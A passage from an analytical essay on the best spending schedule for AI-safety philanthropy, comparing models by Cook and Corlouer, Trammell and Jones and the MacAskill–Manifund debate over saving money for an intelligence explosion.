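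They estimate that V rises by 3% to 6% a year until 2035 and then falls by 5% to 6% a year. This may change the schedule less than one would expect. In the simplest case, with a hazard rate of 10%, a return of 5% and η = 0.3, suppose V rises by 4% a year for nine years and then falls by 5.5% a year. With no other discounting, the best starting spending rate is 15%, the same as with a constant V and a 2% discount rate. Research bought now will still be available in 2035, so the peak in V then is only a weak reason to wait. The fall afterwards also makes a reserve for late arrival less useful.

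Changes in what money can buy are likely to matter more. In the simplest case, if the same spending will buy twice as much progress in year five, for example because the field has more grantmakers, the funder should spend 2^(1/0.7) ≈ 2.7 times as much that year as it otherwise would. Cook and Corlouer suggest letting η vary over time and adding a term for research funded by others. They consider the omission of outside research the model's biggest weakness, especially for funders who expect AGI late.

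The success curve may also need to change with the arrival date. Greenblatt, MacAskill and Taylor all expect early arrival to be riskier even with equal safety spending, so the same preparedness should give a lower chance of success in 2028 than in 2040.

To represent Ord's portfolio, the model would also need separate stocks for work that helps mainly if AGI arrives early and work that helps mainly if it arrives late, along with an estimate of how much each helps in the other case. The model currently counts a unit of research equally whenever AGI arrives, apart from decay, so a funder can use it to decide how much to spend this year but not which arrival date to plan for.

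## Should a funder save money to spend during or after the arrival of AGI?

Nearly all the schedules so far treat AGI as a deadline, after which money can't buy any more safety. As a partial exception, Cook and Corlouer let users of their model add a short warning period before AGI, in which the funder knows when AGI will arrive and can spend some of the remaining money.

To estimate how long this period would last, they imagine that the leading AI company has built AGI but is holding it back because of safety concerns, and ask how far behind a less cautious competitor would be. They guess half a year, with a 90% interval from one month to two years. They expect that the funder could spend only about 10% of its money in that time, because it might not trust the warning, might be unable to sell its assets quickly, and might run into slow transactions.

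They also expect this money to achieve less than earlier spending, because people may panic, useful technical work may only be possible inside secure facilities, and AI companies may be wary of outsiders. But everyone would know what AGI looks like, and people might be more willing to listen. They set the returns exponents for the warning period at 0.05 for research and 0.1 for influence, compared with 0.3 and 0.2 before it.

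Even so, the warning helps a great deal in the model. If the funder can spend 10% of its money over six months, expected success rises by 36%, from 0.32 in the standard case to about 0.43. If it can spend 20% over a year, expected success rises by 56%, to about 0.49. Increasing the whole budget by half raises expected success by only 22%.

### Why a warning can speed up earlier spending

Cook and Corlouer found that being able to spend after a warning raises a funder's best spending rate before it, although one would expect the funder to save more for the warning period. They speculate that the warning period works like a bigger starting budget, which also leads to faster spending in their model.

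The low exponents are a further reason against saving. With an exponent of 0.05, spending $400 million a year on research produces only 1.35 times as much as spending $1 million a year. Almost all of the benefit comes from having some extra time and any money at all, so a funder gains little by arriving with a larger fund. Earlier research matters more, because doubling it makes last-minute research 23% more productive.

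This may also explain why Cook expected the opposite effect in his Monte Carlo simulation, which uses the same exponents before and after the warning. With an exponent of 0.3, spending $400 million a year buys six times as much research as spending $1 million, so saved money is much more useful.

The unit error that Trammell found is in this part of the model, and it comes from using different exponents before and after the warning. Counting money in dollars instead of millions makes every amount a million times larger. This multiplies the research bought in a year by 63 before the warning, when the exponent is 0.3, but only by 2 after it, when the exponent is 0.05. The change of units therefore makes spending after the warning look 32 times less useful relative to spending before it.

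If the user enters spending in billions of dollars, the low exponent even becomes an advantage for amounts below $1 billion. For example, $400 million is then 0.4, and 0.4^0.05 is 0.96, while 0.4^0.3 is 0.76.

In his reply to Trammell, Cook doubted that this reversal occurs when the user counts money in millions. He is probably right, but the 36% and 56% gains still depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. He planned to fix the error by using the same exponent in both periods and multiplying the later returns by a constant, so that a change of unit would affect both periods equally.

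Cook and Corlouer also suggest that a funder who expects AI to improve gradually, and to become very useful for safety research before AGI arrives, can set high returns to research during the warning period. The 2026 argument for saving is a much stronger version of this idea.

### The case for saving most of the money

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) says that such a period could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

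In Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that philanthropists should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, and less before it. They think philanthropists who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously could plausibly see their investments grow 10- to 100-fold, because the market doesn't seem to have priced it in.

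MacAskill and Davidson also expect money to become easier to use. Charities today struggle to grow because they have to find and train good staff. If AI can fully replace human labour, a funder can buy as much skilled work as it can afford. They suggest using AI researchers to speed up biodefence, information security, work on understanding AI systems, and neglected theoretical fields such as population ethics. They also expect price changes to create bargains for funders who adapt faster than large institutions do.

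According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill estimates in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. He showed the draft to a few people but doesn't seem to have published it. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants, thinks the figure should be 30–50%.

Giving 5% of today's money over roughly three and a half years means spending about 1.5% of the remaining capital a year, and giving 30–50% means spending 10–20% a year. If AI safety has $100 billion of capital, which was one estimate before Anthropic's IPO, 5% is about $1.4 billion a year, a little less than the $1.85 billion forecast for 2026 in Manifund's bulletin. The higher range is $9 billion to $14 billion a year before any investment growth, so the field would have to absorb five to eight times as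 much money as it does now.

MacAskill doesn't recommend stopping all spending until then. He thinks donors might find good opportunities to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year now, and that the best grants will often prepare a donor to give more, faster and more effectively then. Manifund replies that such preparation looks much like ordinary giving, because it means starting organisations and learning which grants work.

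### What very high returns do to the spending rate

In the simplest model, delaying spending always looks better if the hazard rate for AGI's arrival is below η times the return. At η = 0.3 and a return of 50% a year, that threshold is 15% a year, so a funder whose median wait for AGI is longer than 4.6 years would always gain by delaying.

| Return | Threshold at η = 0.1 | Threshold at η = 0.3 | Threshold at η = 0.6 |
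|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% | 30% | 60% |

These rates compound continuously, so a fund growing at 50% gains 65% in a year. If the fund instead gains 50% in a year, the threshold at η = 0.3 is 12%.

At η = 0.3, ten times as much money buys twice as much progress. With a constant hazard rate, waiting therefore looks better under this rule whenever the fund would grow more than tenfold before the median date for AGI. Tenfold growth is the low end of MacAskill and Davidson's range, so if they are right about returns and the growth happens by the median date, this model supports waiting even though it treats AGI as a deadline.

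The conclusion is weaker if the boom ends. Suppose the hazard rate is 10%, and the fund grows at 50% a year for five years, which would make it 12 times as large, and at 5% after that. The best schedule starts at 5.6% of capital a year, compared with 12% if the return is always 5%. Over the first five years, the funder spends 34% of today's money instead of 46%. This delays spending noticeably, but 34% is still much more than the draft's 5%.

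High returns also tend to go with short timelines. If AGI is near and investors haven't noticed, AI companies are underpriced, so a funder who expects AGI very soon but only ordinary returns should be able to explain why. Under the simple rule, a funder with a hazard rate of 2.9% and an expected return of 5% would spend 2% a year, while one with a hazard rate of 20% and an expected return of 50% would spend 7%. If the second funder expected only a 5% return, they would spend 26%. Expecting AGI sooner can therefore be a much weaker reason to spend quickly than it seems.

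### Can a funder count on such returns?

In the comments on Dickens's 2026 calculation, a reader, OscarD, argued that it would be reasonable to expect returns of 50–100% a year, given the past performance of AI-focused investment funds. He also offered an argument that doesn't depend on past performance. If AI, robotics, semiconductors and their suppliers make up about 3% of the world's capital today and will make up most of it after an intelligence explosion, owning a share of those industries would multiply an investor's money by about 30 over the coming decade.

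Dickens objected to extrapolating from a few good years. He argued that anyone relying on history should use the long-run market return of about 5%, and that anyone with a specific view of the future has to explain why other investors haven't already acted on it. Stocks that do unusually well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards, and mutual funds that beat the market tend to fall back to average. Without other information, then, a fund's spectacular record is weak evidence that its future returns will be lower.

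This is a good reply to the argument from past performance, but the 3% argument needs a different one. Growing 30-fold in ten years takes about 40% a year, which is below OscarD's range. An industry's share of capital can also rise by more than its current owners' wealth does. Part of the growth could go to investors who buy new shares that AI companies issue to pay for data centres, and part to the founders and backers of companies that don't exist yet. On the other hand, the world's total capital would probably grow too, which would raise returns. The 3% argument makes high returns plausible for someone who already expects an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't support a precise figure.

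Uncertainty about investment returns also matters. A Manifund reader complained that the argument for waiting treats these returns as known and clearly higher than the returns to giving, when both are hard to predict. *Most donors get risk wrong*, a 2026 post, points out that many owners of AI shares hold their wealth in a single stock, and that semiconductor and AI hardware stocks lost more than $1 trillion in July.

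Diminishing returns reduce the value of this kind of risky investment. Suppose an investment has a 10% chance of growing 100-fold and a 90% chance of losing half its value. The money grows about tenfold on average, but at η = 0.3, expected progress rises by only 13%, whereas a guaranteed tenfold increase would double it. If AGI had a 12% chance of arriving before the investment paid off, the funder would do better to spend the money now. A funder therefore can't use an average return of "10x" in these models if most of that average comes from a small chance of a very large gain.

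### How much will later money buy?

Manifund accepts that AI investments could do very well but argues that this wouldn't help a donor who waits very much. The donors who will matter most in a few years already hold AI shares, many of them in Anthropic and OpenAI, so their wealth will grow just as fast. In Manifund's example, a donor can give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding, or wait until the money has grown tenfold. By then, the $100 billion a year expected from other donors will also have grown tenfold, so the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total.

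Growth in share prices cancels out in this example. The donor's share of the total falls from 50% to 1% because other donors can't easily sell their stock yet but will be able to later. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes MacAskill telling *The Sunday Times* in November that the charitable money from Anthropic's IPO would "come online in a staggered way over the next year". *We need unhobbled donors* argues that donors who can already give should therefore do so early, since they can start neglected projects that the largest funders won't.

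Manifund also assumes that impact is proportional to a donor's share of funding, which makes waiting look worse than the models' assumption does. At η = 0.3, adding $1 billion to another $1 billion buys 0.23 units of progress, with money counted in billions. Adding $10 billion to $1 trillion buys 0.024. The donor who waits therefore achieves about a tenth as much as the donor who gives now, instead of the fiftieth implied by Manifund's assumption. Waiting is still much worse if other donors spend that much on the same problems.

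If the progress a funder buys depends on how its spending compares with everyone else's, the relevant return in the simple rule is the growth of its fund minus the growth of other donors' spending. When both grow at 50% a year, this return is zero. With a hazard rate of 10% and η = 0.3, the best spending rate is then 14% of capital a year, or 39% of today's money over three and a half years, which is in the middle of Manifund's range.

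Cheap AI labour could make later money more useful again. Chen and colleagues' AI agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. If an hour of each were equally useful, the same budget would buy about 37 times as much work, which at η = 0.3 means three times as much progress. But those agents already exist, so a funder who spends today can get some of this gain. Manifund similarly says that AI can't yet fully replace people but can already do many tasks.

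A higher η would be a bigger change. Today, a shortage of staff, grantmakers and good projects limits what extra money can achieve. If a funder could turn any sum into useful work by buying more AI labour, η would be close to 1, and another donor's trillion dollars would barely reduce the value of the next dollar. Manifund's objection about other donors would then be much weaker. MacAskill worries that this might not happen, because giving away large sums well may depend on learning from the real world one step at a time, which extra thinking cannot speed up.

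Manifund expects this problem. New organisations need time to work out what to do, build trust among their staff and gain the confidence of outsiders. Funders also need time to learn from the results of earlier grants, and Manifund doubts that going quickly from small to huge amounts works well in practice. Even if a fund grows tenfold by 2030, the extra money can't replace three years of experience. Manifund has an interest in this dispute, because it distributes donors' money and suggests its own programme as a place to send $100 million.

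### Buying AI labour while spending faster

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies and safety, agrees that buying AI labour could be important but draws a different conclusion about spending now. Before Anthropic's IPO, he estimated that almost $100 billion was available for AI safety, though he said another reasonable person put it at about $40 billion. Safety organisations were spending about $1 billion a year. He thought donors had around 30 times more money than these organisations could absorb.

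He could think of only two uses on which almost unlimited money might be spent. One is paying for AI systems to do safety research during an intelligence explosion. He was very unsure how much donors could spend on this effectively, or whether it was even $10 billion. The other is buying control of distant galaxies after superintelligence arrives, if existing property rights survive and money can buy such things. He judged this worse than the safety projects donors could fund today, even if the donors' wealth grew 100-fold relative to the rest of the world's.

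He still recommended spending more now. If funding will rise a lot anyway, an extra dollar is worth more now than it will be later, because good projects are currently short of money. He thought investors could expect returns of more than 100% a year, but said his conclusions didn't depend on this.

His view of diminishing returns helps explain why. He guessed that doubling the field's spending would roughly halve the value of an extra dollar. That implies logarithmic returns to spending, under which the rate of investment return doesn't affect the best spending rate. Even a funder who expects enormous investment returns then has no reason to wait, because a much larger fund spent in a single year would achieve only slightly more. But if AI labour removes the limits on spending, money saved for that time becomes much more valuable.

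Stein-Perlman's two recommendations are compatible because the field has far more money than it can currently use. Doubling its spending from $1 billion to $2 billion a year would still leave nearly all of the $100 billion invested.

### Whether AGI is a deadline at all

The remaining objections concern what money can do once AGI is here. MacAskill and Davidson don't think a funder has to spend everything before then. A reader's comment on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calling their view "so bonkers". He expects that by then either everyone will be dead or humanity will have lost, or things will be going well, with plenty of funding and the best opportunities already gone.

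Manifund thinks that in the world MacAskill describes, humans will already have lost influence. In its view, a funder who waits until AI can replace human workers and then gives AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment would be letting AI take over. A year earlier, MacAskill and Moorhouse made the related argument that people can't always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems.

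We can add the value of later money to the simplest model. Let v be how much progress the remaining fund buys after AGI arrives, as a multiple of what it would buy if the funder spent it all in a single year beforehand. If v = 0, AGI is a complete deadline. With a constant hazard rate, the best spending rate k solves

(1 − η) × k + h × v × k^(1−η) = h − ηr.

With v = 0, this is the formula from the simplest case. A higher v always lowers the spending rate. The table shows what share of today's money the funder spends in the first three and a half years if AGI hasn't arrived by then. It uses η = 0.3 and a hazard rate of 20%, which gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in that time.

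| Value of the fund after AGI arrives, v | Fund grows 50% a year faster than other donors' spending | Fund grows at the same rate as other donors' spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 63% |
| 1 | 13% | 49% |
| 3 | 6% | 31% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |

At v = 3, about the gain from replacing $150 labour with $4 labour, the model gives 6% in one column and 31% in the other. These are close to MacAskill's 5% and the lower end of Manifund's 30–50%. Disagreement about whether a donor's fund will outgrow everyone else's could by itself produce the whole gap between them, though the two sides may not have reasoned this way and other hazard rates give different numbers.

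v is hard to choose because an average over possible futures has to include those where AI has taken over, governments have seized private wealth, or donors have more money than they can use. If money is worth nothing in half of the futures, v has to be 6 in the others to average 3. In the model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, leftover capital also has value, but only if AGI turns out to be safe.

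The value of later money also depends on its purpose. Money meant to prevent an AI takeover has a deadline, although some of it may be useful in the last months or years before then. Money meant to improve a future in which humans stay in control can hold its value for longer. MacAskill gives this second aim more weight than many AI safety donors do. In the October episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (Forethought, 2026), he and Mia Taylor discuss challenges other than AI takeover and how donors might spend money after superintelligence. A funder with both aims could reasonably spend its takeover budget quickly and save much more of the rest.

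Saving also works only if the funder's intentions don't change. A donor who plans to give away a fortune in 2030 may have other priorities by then, especially if the fortune has grown 100-fold. MacAskill and Davidson discuss ways to guard against this, such as irrevocably giving the money to independent foundations with binding constitutions. That would protect the money's purpose, but the people running the foundations would still have to learn how to spend it.

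MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that a small donor, such as someone with $50,000 to give, can still fund the best projects that lack funding today, without waiting for AI to remove the limits on hiring.

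## What if other donors and governments are spending too?

Cook and Corlouer's schedules are for one funder who controls all the money for AI safety. A donor who agrees with such a schedule but controls only part of the money shouldn't simply copy it. Suppose the field has $10 billion and is spending $300 million this year, and a donor with $1 million thinks the field should be spending 10% of its capital, or $1 billion. Giving away 10% of the donor's own money would close $100,000 of the $700 million gap, while giving away all of it would close $1 million. A donor who thought the field should spend only 1% would have equally good reason to save everything.

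The economist Phil Trammell described this strategy in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about patient philanthropy (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). He imagined many separate funds that agree on the best total amount to spend each year. Each fund would save everything if the others were spending too fast, and spend everything if the others were spending too slowly.

For a donor too small to affect the total, the hazard-and-return rule needs one extra term. Waiting a year earns the return r but runs the risk h that AGI arrives first. If other funders' spending grows at a rate g, diminishing returns also reduce what a dollar buys, by (1 − η) × g a year. The donor should give now if

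h + (1 − η) × g > r.

With a hazard rate of 10%, η = 0.3 and other funders' spending growing by 20% a year, waiting is better than spending now only if investments return more than 24% a year. If other funders are cutting back by 20% a year, waiting is better even if the money earns nothing. By Manifund's count, the field is spending 3.2 times as much in 2026 as in 2025. At η = 0.3, an extra dollar in 2026 achieves 44% as much as one did in 2025, unless the field has become better at using money.

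### A patient and an impatient funder

The rule above takes other funders' plans as fixed, but a large funder may react. If a small donor pays for a project that the large funder would have paid for, the large funder has more left for later, and total spending may hardly change.

Trammell models spending over time as a game between funders who share a goal but differ in patience. Each funder chooses a spending plan, and progress depends on their combined spending. In equilibrium, no funder would gain by changing only its own plan.

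In *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience*, Cook explains why the patient funder may spend nothing at first. It wants to pay only for projects that achieve a lot per dollar. The impatient funder has a lower standard, so it already pays for all of those projects and some weaker ones. Any money the patient funder adds would in effect go to the weaker projects, so it does better to wait until the impatient funder has run out of money.

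In a numerical example, two funders each have $100 million, earn 5% a year and have a 2% discount rate. Returns to their combined spending are logarithmic, so a funder on its own would spend a share of its capital each year equal to its hazard rate plus its discount rate. Expecting AGI sooner therefore has the same effect on spending as being more impatient. One funder thinks the hazard rate is 18%, which means a median wait of about four years for AGI, and would spend 20% of its capital a year. The other thinks the hazard rate is 3%, which means a median wait of 23 years, and would spend 5%.

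| Years from now, if AGI has not arrived | Total yearly spending if each ignores the other | Total yearly spending in equilibrium | Who pays in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25 million | $25 million | Impatient funder |
| 4 | $16 million | $14 million | Impatient funder |
| 8 | $11 million | $7.5 million | Impatient funder, whose money is nearly gone |
| 20 | $6 million | $7.5 million | Patient funder |

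The patient funder spends nothing for eight years, while its fund grows to $150 million. The impatient funder starts out spending 25% of its capital instead of 20%, because it knows the other will pay for the later years. This increase offsets what the patient funder holds back, so total spending at the start is the same as if each had ignored the other.

The wait depends on how much money each side has. If the funders would spend at rates a and b on their own, and have capital A and B, the patient funder waits

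ln(1 + aA/(bB)) / a years.

If the patient funder had $1 billion instead of $100 million, it would wait less than two years before spending. Trammell once estimated that a perfectly patient funder should wait about fifty years if the only other funder of the cause is equally rich and as impatient as people usually are. The formula gives 46 years if that impatience is 2% a year and both funders face a 1% yearly risk of losing everything. With AGI hazard rates of 10% or 20%, the impatient funder spends its money much sooner.

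Both funders could do slightly better by agreeing to start total spending at $20.5 million and reduce it more slowly. Each would value this as much as having 1% to 2% more money to spend every year. Cook suggests a similar trade between small donors. Someone who wants to save gives now to projects chosen by someone who wants to spend. A few years later, the second donor reciprocates by saving, or by giving to the first donor's choice.

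If funders share the same values and beliefs, and the large one already spends at the best rate, a small one doesn't need to compensate by spending faster or slower. Cook therefore wants people who call themselves patient to say which belief makes them patient. They might expect AGI later, see fewer good projects now, think money will still be useful after AGI, or worry that the large funder's money isn't secure. His own preference for faster spending depends mainly on AI timelines. He would almost certainly change his mind if he thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive after 2100.

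### Can the field count as one funder?

Trammell broadly approved of Cook and Corlouer's method for the case where one funder controls the whole AI safety budget and its spending doesn't change what AI developers and others do. A funder with only part of the budget faces a game, and games quickly become too hard to solve as the modeller adds realistic detail. He didn't know whether a single-funder model or a simplified game was better for AI safety, but thought the single-funder model might well be good enough.

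Cook called this a fair point. The project had started with the narrower question of how to fund work to prevent AI from causing vast amounts of suffering, a field with essentially one large funder. Work on existential risk has more large funders, but Cook thought they could still be treated as one funder because they share the goal of preventing an AI catastrophe.

The two funders in the example also share a goal, but one of them spends nothing for eight years because they disagree about when AGI will arrive. MacAskill and Manifund disagree at least as much about how fast to spend. The single-funder assumption is more plausible for this year's grants than for those of the next few years. More than half of this year's grants probably come from Coefficient Giving, but over the next few years the owners of AI company shares will start to give on a large scale.

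Cook also guessed that most safety work doesn't change how AI companies behave. But Cook and Corlouer mention that heavy spending on AI risk may draw attention to AI and speed up its development. A funder with enough influence might instead delay AGI, for example through laws that slow AI development. They suggest letting the timeline distribution depend on influence, but expect this to matter little if AGI is near, because funders could do little to delay it. If it does matter, influence is worth more than they assume in their schedules.

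### Research paid for by others

A funder's plans also depend on research it doesn't pay for, such as work at universities and AI companies. Cook and Corlouer leave such research out of their model and see this as its biggest weakness. They write that, to a first approximation, a small amount of outside research doesn't change the best schedule, and a large amount makes the funder's schedule irrelevant.

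Between these extremes, outside research can make early spending more valuable. The table uses the medium-difficulty curve, where the chance of success today is 10%. It shows how many percentage points one extra unit of preparedness adds to that chance when other people's work adds zero, two or five units a year.

| AGI arrives in | No outside work | 2 units a year | 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
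| 0 years | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 years | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 years | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| 40 years | 0.9 | 0.03 | almost 0 |

With two outside units a year and AGI arriving in ten years, a funder's own unit is worth almost three times as much as it would be without outside work. By year 40, others have nearly solved the problem, and the same unit is worth almost nothing. With five outside units a year, this happens within 20 years. A funder who expects others to do a lot should therefore put less weight on late arrival and keep a smaller reserve for it.

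Users of the model can approximate outside research in two unsatisfactory ways. They can let research grow in proportion to the existing stock, but this growth is exponential and soon explodes. If they raise the discount rate instead, other people's solution always comes as a complete surprise. Cook and Corlouer suggest adding a separate term for outside research. They also suggest treating the funder's money as a way to speed up progress that would happen anyway. If the money brings a solution forward by two years, it makes a difference only if AGI arrives during those two years.

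Future donors create a similar problem for anyone who saves. In the interview, Trammell imagines a two-thirds chance that new money will leave a long-term fund with nothing useful to pay for, which cuts the expected value of saving to a third. He didn't think this would settle the question, because money grows roughly a thousandfold over a century at 7%. But over ten years at 5%, it grows to only 1.63 times the original amount, and a third of that is 0.54 times the original. Under those odds, a funder who expects AGI within a decade would need a reason other than investment growth to wait.

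### How much should a whole society spend?

Governments could eventually spend far more than donors. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of its income a society should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even if its members care only about their own lives.

In the model, a typical person splits their income between consumption and safety spending for a fixed period, ten years in the main case. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and more safety spending makes extinction less likely. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

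s/(1 − s) = E × δ × L,

where δ is the risk of extinction, E is the percentage by which that risk falls if spending rises by 1%, and L is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption.

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. Consumption is about $56,000 per person a year, so L is about 180. With a 1% risk and E = 0.01, which Jones considers cautious, the formula gives 1.8% of GDP. He also points to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their economic activity.

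In his detailed calculations, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks from 0% to 2% and periods from 5 to 20 years. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

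These figures are from the March 2025 version, and they appear to be too high for Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income, or $88,000 per person if a year of income is $56,000. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The figures are probably too high because the model measures the value of life in single years of consumption but counts ten years of safety spending as only one year's. The 1.8% estimate has the same problem, and the formula should give about 0.18% a year if the spending lasts ten years.

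If the model counts every year's cost in full, the best spending in the main case is zero, and it becomes positive only once the risk is above about 2.4%. The model gives 8.3% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, and again gives 15.8% at a risk of 10%. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His conclusion that society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year therefore still holds at those estimates, but not at a risk of 1%.

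Altruism raises the optimal amount to spend. When Jones adds a future generation as large as the present population, the optimal share of GDP in his main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. A later extension of the model uses foreign aid budgets to estimate how much people value strangers' lives, which raises the simple estimate from 1.8% to 4% of GDP. Both results start from figures that appear to contain the same error, so the rough doubling is more informative than the percentages. For someone who already gives most of their money away, the extension gives the same advice as usual, which is to fund whatever saves the most lives per dollar.

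Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, calls Jones's main conclusion "incontrovertible" but points out that he doesn't say who would do the spending. She suggests that each national government could act for its own citizens, which would put governments in the same kind of game as donors. If the risk is 10% and the model counts every year's cost, the world as a whole would choose to spend 15.8% of its income. A country that pays alone and counts only its own citizens' lives would spend 1.4% if it had a quarter of the world economy, and nothing if it had a tenth. Either country would have even less reason to contribute if others were already paying.

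### Shares of GDP and shares of a fund

Jones assumes that everyone knows when the danger will come. In his main case, the best spending level is 16.9% of GDP a year if it comes in five years, 15.8% if it comes in ten and 10.2% if it comes in twenty. With a 10% risk and every year's cost counted, the figures are 28%, 16% and 6%, so a near date raises spending more than in his version. The simulations vary the date, but each simulated society knows its own date. The model therefore can't show whether the early or late tail of a timeline distribution should change spending.

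These percentages are also shares of GDP, which a country produces anew each year, whereas a philanthropic fund that spends 1% of its capital has less left to invest. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell says that funders should count future income as part of their assets when calculating a spending rate. If a country's income grows by 2% a year and the interest rate is 5%, its future income is worth about 33 times its current GDP. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years uses about 0.3% of that wealth, while a fund that spends 1% of its capital a year for ten years uses almost 10%.

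The two kinds of model also give very different estimates of how much safety money can buy. In Jones's main case, spending a full year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. In Cook and Corlouer's standard case, a $4 billion budget raises expected success by about 30 percentage points compared with almost no budget. If Cook and Corlouer are even roughly right, governments could buy a great deal of safety for much less than 1% of GDP.

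One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than 150 times what Manifund expects safety funders to give in 2026. If governments spent that much, an extra private dollar would buy about 3% as much research as it does now, assuming η = 0.3. Donors who expect this should fund research before government spending starts, while those who doubt it will happen could try to persuade governments to spend. A $10 million campaign with a 1% chance of adding $10 billion of government spending would add $100 million on average.
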